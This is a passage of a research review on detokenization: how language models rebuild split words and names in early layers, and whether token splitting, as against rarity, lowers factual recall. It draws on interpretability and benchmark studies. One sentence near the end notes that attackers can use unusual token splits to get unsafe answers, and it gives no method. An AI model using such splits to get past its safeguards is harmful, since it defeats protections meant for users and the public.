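A tokenizer may split the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", none of which refers to a person. Before a model can use anything it has learned about Layla, it has to combine these fragments into a representation of the whole name. Researchers call this process detokenization, and most of it happens in the model's early layers.

A language model is a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Attention adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the hidden state at each position separately. In these models, attention adds information only from earlier positions, so if "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la", the position of "L"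 receives nothing from the other two fragments. The position of the last fragment is the first where information from all the parts of the name can be combined.

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) traced how a model rebuilds "Layla" from its tokens. They copied the hidden state from one position and layer, put it in place of a token's embedding in a new prompt ("In English: X, X, X,"), and let the model continue. If the model then writes a word, the hidden state must have contained enough information to spell it. The hidden state above "ay" already produced "Lay" at the first layer, and the one above "la" produced "Layla" at the fifth. Words in several other languages, including Gujarati, were also built up from the beginning of the word.

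This test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to disrupt the process and check what the model can no longer do.

### The inner lexicon and token erasure

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B, using words from Wikipedia that its tokenizer splits. Given hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. It succeeded from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that models have an inner lexicon, a learned store of words that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but still incomplete.

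The words that models fail to rebuild seem to include rare ones. In another experiment, a simple classifier used the last fragment's hidden state to separate real words from shuffled fragments, with up to 89% accuracy. The real words it misclassified were often rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism".

They also found signs that attention and the feed-forward networks play different roles. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the last fragment of a two-token word attended more to the token before it than a one-token word did. In the next layers it attended less. The feed-forward networks then produced outputs resembling the whole word, a few layers before the word appeared in the hidden state.

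To test whether those outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They could normally read the whole word from the hidden state at "ing" 85% of the time. Deleting the feed-forward outputs that resembled the word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, reduced this to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

The same deletion also made the model worse at recalling facts. The model named the capital of 95% of countries when the country's name was one token, and of 88% when the researchers split the name in two. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, but deleting the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. Splitting the names therefore reduced accuracy much less than stopping the model from rebuilding them.

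Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the ones before it. The same happened at the last token of split words such as "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer divides into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues called the effect token erasure and suggested that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites its parts.

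They then tried to list Llama 2's inner lexicon by searching 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences with strong erasure. The search returned about 1,800 sequences, and 45% of them were split words or names, but it found less than 2% of the split words in the articles. Erasure is therefore a poor test of whether a particular word is in the lexicon, even though the effect is clear on average.

How attention finds the right fragments is partly visible in the weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, broke the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into separate terms. One of them depends mainly on which two tokens are involved:

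T(i, j) = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the current token, eⱼ is the embedding of an earlier token, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The σ terms only adjust the scale. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own W. When the current token was "tarian", one head gave its highest score to "Liber", the other part of "Libertarian". For " Jackson", another head ranked " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest. Other terms in the score favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are.

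So the model has stored some token pairings directly in its weights. It presumably learned them from text where the two tokens appeared together, so this mechanism would help less with fragments that rarely appear together.

### The Word Factory experiments

These studies left open what attention and the feed-forward network each contribute. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens. The unsplit word then served as a reference for how well the model had rebuilt the split one. Their measure, canonicity, compares the hidden states of the two versions near the end of the network, at layer 30:

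canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

A value of 1 means the two hidden states point in the same direction. The model's most probable next token matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

A model can handle the same word well or badly depending on how it is split. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Both "advance" and "d" are common tokens, so rarity did not cause the error.

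Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs of split words. The two words in each pair shared one fragment, and the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. They copied the output of a single component at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much of the gap in canonicity this closed.

| | Pairs sharing the last fragment | Pairs sharing the first fragment |
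|---|---|---|
| Successful example | po + or (0.91) | fo + lder (0.94) |
| Failed example | err + or (0.48) | fo + od (0.51) |
| Gap closed by copying layer 1's attention output | 53% | 1% |
| Most that copying one feed-forward output closed | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

"Poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or") end in the same fragment, so the last position starts with the same embedding in both. Any difference there has to come from the first fragment, and only attention can carry it over. Copying the attention output from "poor" into "error" therefore moved the model's final representation towards "poor". In "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od"), attention brings nearly the same information from "fo", so copying it changes almost nothing. The difference between these words depends on how the feed-forward network combines that information with "lder" or "od".

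Layer 1 is the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter also count from zero. Its attention step has a similar but much weaker effect in ordinary text. For pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

Attention carries a weak signal. Three attention heads account for most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (a cosine similarity of 0.05). The feed-forward network does the combining. When Busigin and Pinter raised its output from zero to normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored word would have produced a sudden jump. The smooth rise counts against a literal inner lexicon, though Kaplan and colleagues had already described theirs as "soft", building words from several vectors.

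### Longer words and other models

Words split into more fragments take more layers to rebuild, but the number of layers does not grow in proportion to the number of fragments. Busigin and Pinter measured the layer by which the last position contained enough information to close 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was layer 2 for words in two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

Each fragment in the middle of a word relays information from earlier fragments within a window of two or three layers, about one layer later than the fragment before it. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by 9% in words of three fragments and 21% in words of five. Much of the information evidently reaches the last fragment without passing through them.

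Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The depth varied with how each model represents token order. Rotary encoding and ALiBi make the distance between two tokens directly available to attention, while older models learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
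|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | layers 1–3 | layers 2–5 | layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | layer 5 | layer 10 | layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | layers 5–10 | layers 8–14 | layers 11–17 |

The tokenizer doesn't explain this pattern. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and training text, but GPT-J rebuilt two-fragment words by layer 1 and GPT-Neo only by layer 5. GPT-J is also larger, but the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, needed only three layers. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but have not tested, that a model with absolute positions must first identify which token is the previous one.

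### When rebuilding fails

If the early layers do most of the work, their hidden states should show whether it succeeded. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the early hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

The probe scores a new word by how far its hidden state extends along d. In Llama 2 7B, at layer 2, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. An AUROC of 0.94 means a randomly chosen successful split gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures leave out the middle 60% of words, which would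 be harder to classify.

A probe like this could warn of a misread word before the model writes its answer, but nobody has shown that it works for names. Names that always take several tokens have no unsplit version for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude them. The failures they found may also be unusually frequent, because "error" rarely if ever appears as "err" and "or" in training, whereas "Layla" regularly appears as "L", "ay" and "la" if the model's tokenizer splits it that way.

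In an even harsher test, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models single letters and checked how many of the original tokens could be identified from the hidden states (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*). At the best layer, they recovered about 96% in Gemma 2 9B, 51% to 55% in Qwen2.5 7B and 56% to 71% in Llama 3.2 3B, depending on the set of questions. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. In Qwen, the share recovered fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more characters.

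Yang and colleagues also found that recovery fell when they blocked attention between letters of the same token in the first five layers. When they removed the recovered tokens from the hidden states, starting in the early layers, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Removing them only in later layers made little difference, which suggests that the models had already used the information.

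But the recovery score doesn't reliably predict performance. When words were split into single letters, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points, although barely half of its tokens were recoverable. Llama's accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points, although its recovery score was similar or higher. Either the method misses words that Qwen has rebuilt, or Qwen doesn't need to rebuild all of them. The relationship is clearer within model families, as smaller versions of Qwen and Gemma recovered less in the early layers and lost more accuracy.

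### Where facts about a name gather

Much research on factual recall assumes that a model gathers information about a subject at the subject's last token. Feucht and colleagues trace this view to a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, which found facts about "The Space Needle" concentrated at its final fragment, "le". A possible explanation is that the model can attend only to earlier tokens, and at "Space" the text could still be about the Space Needle, a space station or the film *Space Jam*. An earlier fragment is sometimes enough, as "The Eiff" may be for the Eiffel Tower.

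In 2023, Geva and colleagues described factual recall as a process with three steps. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at its last token. Information about what the question asks for, such as a capital, moves to the end of the prompt. Attention then moves the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt.

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the timing on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for the capital of Japan. Copying the hidden state at "Japan" into the position of "France" made the model answer "Tokyo". In the early and middle layers, such swaps worked 90% to 100% of the time across all the prompts, while copying the hidden state at the end of the prompt worked only about 2% of the time. This pattern reversed in the late layers. The reversal came at around layer 20 of 32 in Llama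 3 8B, well after the depth at which similar models have rebuilt a split word.

Agarwal used familiar words such as "France" and "gold" as subjects. The results support the view that facts stay at the subject until late in the process, but they don't show how well the last fragment represents a rare name split into several fragments.

### What the last token leaves out

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this with names from news articles, 87% of which took two or more tokens. They gave the model the hidden state of a name's last token, along with a trained vector that prompted it to write out the full name. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with under 3 billion parameters, reproduced 64% of the names exactly. When also given the original sentence, it reproduced 93%.

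For about a third of the names, the model could not recover the exact name from the last token alone, though that token still held far more than the end of the name. With arbitrary sequences of three tokens, the same method succeeded only 9% of the time. Many of the answers that failed the exact-match test were close in meaning. The model wrote "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini" (both are Italian football managers) and "Yangon" for "Rangoon" (the same city).

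Morand and colleagues then sorted the names by their number of tokens and their frequency in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Frequency mattered more. Rare names tend to have more tokens, but even when a common name had several, the last one was usually enough for the model to reproduce it in full. The names that the model could not reproduce without the sentence were rare.

A single hidden state has enough space to hold a whole name. For almost any name of reasonable length, Morand and colleagues could train a single vector that made the model write it. They suggest that a model seldom needs to store a whole name this way, because attention can copy the spelling from the text.

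This also helps reconcile their result with token erasure. The model can replace the fragments of a familiar name with a representation of the person or place, then reproduce the spelling from memory. It has no such memory for an unfamiliar name, and the spelling remains spread over the earlier tokens.

Averaging the hidden states of all a name's tokens made the name easier to reproduce but made facts harder to extract. In one test, Morand and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a landmark's country, and it worked best on the last token alone. The last token may be the best single place to look for facts about a name, even when it doesn't contain the whole name. However, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) shows a case in which a Llama model's attention to "Jörmungandr", a serpent in Norse myth, did not centre on the last token.

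### What this predicts about split names

If models rebuild names in this way, splitting a name need not stop them from recalling facts about it. If the tokenizer always splits a common name into the same four pieces, a model should handle it about as well as an equally common name kept whole. Errors should be more frequent when the fragments rarely appeared together in the training data. This can happen because the name is rare, or because a typo or unexpected capital letter makes the tokenizer split a common name in an unfamiliar way. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that errors are also more likely in smaller models and in languages that a model doesn't officially support.

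When a name is rare in the training data, a model gets little practice at rebuilding it from tokens and also sees few facts about it. To isolate the effect of splitting, a test has to compare equally frequent names with different numbers of tokens, or give the model the same name split in different ways.

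## Whether split names are recalled less accurately

Some models answer questions about split names less accurately than questions about whole ones. But split names are mostly rare, and a model would know little about rare subjects with any tokenizer, so the difference alone doesn't show that splitting causes the errors. Rarity is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

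### How much rarity alone explains

Models recall facts about obscure subjects less reliably than facts about famous ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B correctly answered 52% of questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 5% of those about the subjects with the fewest. The pattern also appears in newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4's recall was 34% for the least documented group and 47% for the most documented, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 35% and 47%.

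Page views and database entries only approximate how often a fact occurs in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used counts from the training text itself. In each of eight languages, the model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often. In Russian, it recalled facts almost perfectly once they occurred more than 1,000 times.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose a model answers 52% of questions about popular names and 5% of questions about obscure ones, whether or not the tokenizer splits them. Suppose also that the tokenizer keeps 80% of the popular names whole but only 10% of the obscure ones. With one question for each of 1,000 popular and 1,000 obscure names, the results would be:

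| | Whole names | Split names |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 416 of 800 correct | 104 of 200 correct |
| Obscure | 5 of 100 correct | 45 of 900 correct |
| All | 421 of 900 (47%) | 149 of 1,100 (14%) |

Accuracy is more than three times as high for whole names, although splitting has no effect at all in this example.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Matching names on frequency is hard because documents also refer to people by nicknames, titles and pronouns. *LMEnt* (2025) helps by linking mentions in the training text to entities, so that "the 47th president" counts as a mention of Donald Trump.

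How often a text mentions a person also differs from how often it uses a particular name for them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by testing 14,672 facts, each under the subject's usual name and at least one alternative from Wikipedia's redirect pages. For Pythia-12B, an open model with public training text, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.14 with the subject's frequency when the name's frequency was held constant, and of 0.07 with the name's frequency when the subject's was held constant. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that matching names on the frequency of their spelling alone would not remove all the confounding.

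Another complication is that parts of a name can give away the answer. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, a test of factual knowledge, left out questions such as who makes the Apple Watch. Drug names are a more systematic case, because standard endings show what class a drug belongs to. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as "dimicillin", and models often treated them as real members of the class, in this case antibiotics. To measure how far a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, they compared the probabilities it gave to the correct definition:

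affix score = (p_ending − p_invented) / (p_real − p_invented)

Here p_real is the probability for the real name, p_ending the probability for an invented stem with the real ending, and p_invented the probability for a wholly invented word. If a model gave the definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.8 for "dimicillin" and 0.1 for "dimiglimto", the score would be 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

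OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 115. It preferred the correct definition 87% of the time for the first group and 88% for the second. High accuracy on a name is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned that particular name. Relying on the ending also led models to sometimes attribute one drug's properties to another with the same ending.

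Answers can be split too, and older tests left such answers out. LAMA, an influential test from 2019, accepted only single-token answers. Wiland and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a model from the same period, splits 88% of the names of 194 United Nations member countries. On average, 63% of the questions in LAMA's main part would be unusable with RoBERTa. Their test instead puts each possible answer in a full sentence and checks which sentence the model gives the highest probability.

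### Tokenization penalties

In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more errors on text with badly split words. They ran four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks: classifying questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, recalling geographical facts, finding names in sentences, solving school mathematics problems and writing code.

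They gave every split word a penalty and every whole word none. Three of the penalties depend only on the model's output matrix. They measure how unusual a word's tokens are within the vocabulary, how closely they resemble unused tokens, and how far apart neighbouring tokens are. The fourth, the contextual penalty, uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens as it reads the sentence:

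CP(w) = (c / k) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the k tokens of the word w

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. The weight c is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for all other words, including names.

The contextual penalty did best, and was significantly higher for inputs that the model got wrong in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task, at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two such results for a single penalty, though Pawar and colleagues tried several penalties and several ways of combining them. A simple count of split words reached significance in 12 combinations.

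Length may explain some of these results. In the name-finding task, one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so a sentence with more names gave the model more chances to fail. The total number of tokens was also significantly higher for wrong answers in all four models.

The geography task comes closest to testing recall, because the model had to answer 2,879 questions from memory. The p-values below come from a one-sided test, which can detect only whether wrong answers had higher values than correct ones.

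| Model | Correct answers | p for number of split words | p for contextual penalty (three worst words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 75.1% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 0.998 | 0.078 |

Word splitting was associated with wrong answers in Phi, Mistral and Qwen, but not in Llama. Llama's one-sided p-value was 0.998 because the questions it answered correctly contained more split words than the ones it got wrong. Llama's large vocabulary doesn't explain the exception, because Qwen also has a large vocabulary.

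The contextual penalty also measures how unfamiliar a name is to the model. Suppose a tokenizer splits two names into two tokens each, and the model gives the first token of each a probability of 0.1. If the model has learned one name well, it may give that name's second token a probability of 0.9, and the penalty is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. If it has barely learned the other name and gives its second token a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is 0.9. Both names have two tokens, so the difference comes entirely from what the model has learned.

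Llama's results fit this reading, since its errors seem to have been associated with improbable tokens rather than with splitting itself. In a second, rank-based test by Pawar and colleagues, the contextual penalty became significant for Llama (p = 0.002), while the association with the number of split words was still in the opposite direction (p = 0.992).

Two of the geography questions are small examples of this. Phi's tokenizer splits Helsinki into three tokens and Mistral's splits it into four, yet all four models placed the city in Finland. All four gave the wrong country for the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, which is in Bulgaria. Their answers were Slovenia, Russia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. Few documents mention this waterfall, so a single token for its name would probably not have helped much.

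Pawar and colleagues did not compare places that are equally common in training text. They describe their result as a correlation and bad tokenization as "a weak cause" of errors, one among many.

### Names that are also ordinary words

Models can even perform worse on names that are kept whole. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out a name, such as that of a dish or a town, from short texts in Arabic and in English translation. Llama 3.3 70B identified 99% of Arab place names in English but only 81% in Arabic, compared with 96% of Western place names in Arabic.

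When Naous and Xu sorted the Arab place names by number of tokens, models did worst on those that were a single token, especially if the token was also an ordinary Arabic word. The name of the dish "makloube", for example, is spelled the same as an adjective meaning "flipped". Models were more accurate on names with more tokens. The pattern was clearest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has about 93,000 Arabic tokens in its vocabulary.

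This is probably because a frequent word gets its own token, and the same token is used for a town with that name. The token's embedding mostly reflects the ordinary meaning, because the word usually has that meaning in the training data. The model then has to infer from context that the word is a name. Western names rarely have this problem in Arabic, because most of them have no other meaning in that language.

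This also complicates the link between frequency and accuracy. Models did best on names that occurred between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web collection. They did worse on names that occurred fewer than ten times and on those that occurred more than a million times, many of which were ordinary words. A researcher who counts every occurrence of the string, rather than only mentions of the place, would greatly overestimate how much a model has read about a town with such a name.

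The study does not show that splitting these names would help. A word with two meanings remains ambiguous however many tokens it takes, and the words that get single tokens are also the most likely to have several meanings. In addition, the task was to find a name in a given text, which does not require recalling facts about what it names.

Fragments can be ambiguous in the same way. An earlier paper about BERT, also called *What's in a Name?* (2020), found no significant link between the number of tokens in a name and accuracy at correcting grammar. But when the tokenizer split the name "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", the model deleted the name, probably because it treated "In" as an unnecessary preposition.

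### Changing the name and keeping the question

Researchers can also keep the fact the same and change only the names in a question. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) did this with 1,742 facts and nine models. A typical question described someone travelling to a country on business and asked which official language to use on local forms. The traveller's name was English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese, always written in Latin letters.

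The names made little difference. Llama 8B's accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 80.0%, and the largest drop in any model, compared with English names, was 1.1 percentage points. Replacing real names with invented ones that did not occur in several large text collections had no consistent effect. But the names belonged to a traveller mentioned in the question, while the fact concerned the country, whose name stayed the same. The results suggest that an unfamiliar name elsewhere in the question does little to reduce accuracy. They don't show whether a model can recall facts about a person whose name the tokenizer splits.

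*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much less accurately OLMo 3 7B Think then answered questions about the documents. If familiarity with the names helped the model, its accuracy should have fallen more on documents with more frequent names. The correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. However, averaging over all the names in a document is crude and could hide an effect of individual names.

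Nishida and colleagues changed the name of the subject itself, which is a better test of recall. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. But it gave the wrong sport for José García Castro and the right one for Pepillo II, the name he played under.

Across 13 models, answers changed least when the two names differed only in spelling, such as accents, capitals or punctuation. They changed more often with pseudonyms and other alternative names, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. This is some evidence against token count as the main cause, because initialisms are short and usually need few tokens, while a missing accent or changed capital can alter how a tokenizer splits a name. But the main analyses do not include token counts, and the alternative names also differ in frequency and ambiguity.

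In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt to vary the number of tokens per name. They showed models two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked whether they belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5 7B recognized 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. Its tokenizer splits names into about three times as many tokens in Devanagari.

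Familiar spelling evidently mattered more to accuracy than the number of tokens. Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic methods, which reduced their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably recover. It recovered when they used the spelling that people normally write, which the automatic methods reproduced for less than 5% of names.

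Part of the gap came from Qwen's tendency to answer "no" rather than from a lack of knowledge. It correctly rejected nearly all the pairs that did not match. When the researchers added a constant to its score for "yes", its accuracy on held-out Devanagari pairs, averaged over matching and non-matching ones, rose from 53% to 88%.

### Matching names on frequency

No published study appears to compare how accurately models recall facts about equally frequent people or places whose names take different numbers of tokens. The closest studies either control for frequency but measure something other than recall, or measure behavior without fully controlling for frequency.

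*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) studied first names in multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer. For each of 686 names, the study recorded which wrong answers misled BERT when the name appeared in a question. One-token names and names split into several tokens produced clearly different patterns of error, even within the same gender and ethnic group. The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. However, one-token names are also more common, and the main experiment did not match the names on frequency.

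Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, did match them. They formed 200 pairs in which one first name was a single token in three recent models and the other took two or three tokens. The names in each pair were similar in frequency, length and demographic associations. Prompts described, for example, a candidate for a fellowship, and the researchers read the probabilities of various adjectives from one of the model's intermediate layers:

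S(name) = Σ P(a | name) wₐ, summed over the adjectives a

The weight wₐ is positive for adjectives that fit the quality being scored and larger for stronger ones, so "excellent" counts for more than "promising". One-token names scored higher on average for promise (by 0.13), competence (0.07) and trustworthiness (0.05). They also scored higher for clinical concern (0.06), which was measured with adjectives such as "worried" and "ill", so these names were not simply rated more favourably.

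At the last layer, just before the output, the difference became smaller for promise and reversed for competence and clinical concern. In Ministral, one of the three models, the difference for trustworthiness was reversed even in the intermediate layer.

The frequency control is limited because the counts come from Florida's voter register rather than from training text. A name that is common among Florida voters may be rare on the web, or the reverse. If two names are equally common among these voters, the one with its own token is probably more common in text, because tokenizers tend to give frequent strings their own tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in training, and they do not claim that tokenization alone caused the difference.

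Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found a better way to deal with frequency. They used the point at which BPE stops adding tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the last string to get its own token is hardly more frequent than the next one, which just misses out and remains in two pieces. Lesci and colleagues trained their own models and compared strings on either side of the limit, a method called regression discontinuity:

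ψ = E[Y | just inside the limit] − E[Y | just outside the limit]

Y is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the string, averaged over the string's occurrences in text. They estimated the jump by fitting a trend to about 5,000 strings around the limit.

In a model with 57 million parameters, ψ was 2.88, so a string was more than 17 times as probable when it had its own token. In a model with 850 million parameters, ψ was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect fell sharply early in training but did not disappear, and in the small model it later grew again. A perfect model would show no effect, because the characters are the same whether they form one token or two.

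This is good evidence that splitting has an effect separate from that of rarity. But it only covers how likely a model is to write a string. A model might be less likely to give a split name as an answer and still recall as much about the person when the name appears in a question. The models were also small by current standards, and most of the strings near the limit were presumably not names.

The alternative is to split the names in the same question in different ways. This holds the fact and its frequency constant, but the model has seen only one of those splits in training.

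## What changes when the same text is split differently

Researchers don't need to match names on frequency if they give one model the same text split into different tokens. They can also avoid it by training several models in the same way with different tokenizers and asking them the same questions.

### Splitting a prompt in new ways

Zheng and colleagues changed the tokenization of whole prompts given to three instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to answer requests. In one version, they split each token at random into vocabulary entries, with all possible splits, including the whole token, equally likely. The token " cat" has the eight tokenizations listed earlier, so it would stay whole one time in eight. Longer tokens usually have more possible splits, so they seldom stay whole. In the other version, they split all the text into single characters.

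The models kept most of their performance on 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, when the text was split in ways they had not seen in training. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept an average of 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When the text was split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

Two of the benchmarks bear directly on factual recall. In WikidataQA the model completes factual statements, and in TriviaQA it answers general knowledge questions.

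| Benchmark | Model | Canonical | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikidataQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| WikidataQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| WikidataQA | OLMo 2 7B | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 2 7B | 70.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |

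Within each row, the questions and the model's weights stayed the same, so the losses come from the split. Their size varies widely between models. Qwen and OLMo answered the same share of TriviaQA questions correctly with canonical tokens, but random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1 percentage point and OLMo's by 22. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose less accuracy, because the three models ranked in the same order on normal accuracy as on robustness to random splits. However, three models is a small sample, and these also differ in their training data and tokenizers.

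The losses probably overstate the effect of ordinary splitting on a familiar name, because the model was trained on that name's usual pieces. The random splits may better represent what happens with a rare name, whose pieces hardly ever appeared together in training. The experiment also split the entire prompt, so a model may have misinterpreted the question rather than failed to recognize its subject.

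Finer splits lowered scores more. Zheng and colleagues tested this by randomly skipping some of BPE's merges to vary how many extra tokens a text needed. The models kept more of their original score when they wrote short answers than when they picked from options. Llama kept 90.3% on short answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. A possible reason is that models answer in canonical tokens even after an unusual prompt, so a longer answer gives them some normally tokenized text to continue from. On a few tasks, including arithmetic and letter counting, a different split improved Llama's accuracy.

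### Why instruction tuning matters

Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 requests split into single characters. At most 32% of the words the models wrote in response were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One model began its response to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the problem disappeared after supervised instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses.

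To find out which part of this training mattered, they tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B in several ways and again gave it requests in single characters:

| Training data | Share of words on the common list |
|---|---|
| Requests and responses with the usual chat markers | 79% |
| Requests and responses run together without markers | 7% |
| Responses cut in two, with chat markers between the parts | 18% |

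The model needed both real request-response pairs and a marked boundary between them. The exact markers mattered less, since plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels also worked.

Zheng and colleagues propose that base models can interpret text that is split unusually but treat the splits as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the user writes badly.

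Two tests with Llama 3.1 8B support this. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in single characters, correcting any typos. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. In the second, the model was given a misspelled word in normal tokens beside the correct word in single characters and had to identify the misspelled one. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%; guessing would give 50%.

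Instruction tuning therefore seems to change what a model writes after an unusual split more than what it understands. However, this evidence comes from 500 common English words, and the factual benchmarks tested only instruction-tuned models. How well a base model recalls facts about a rare name in an unfamiliar split remains unknown. A fluent answer also doesn't mean that the model behaves normally in other ways, since attackers can use unusual splits to get unsafe answers.

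### When a model rewrites a word as itself

The misspelling test shows that a model can recognize a word but not that its spelling is correct. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for a similar confusion in the text models write. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, skipping very common words, and told open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only the bracketed words.

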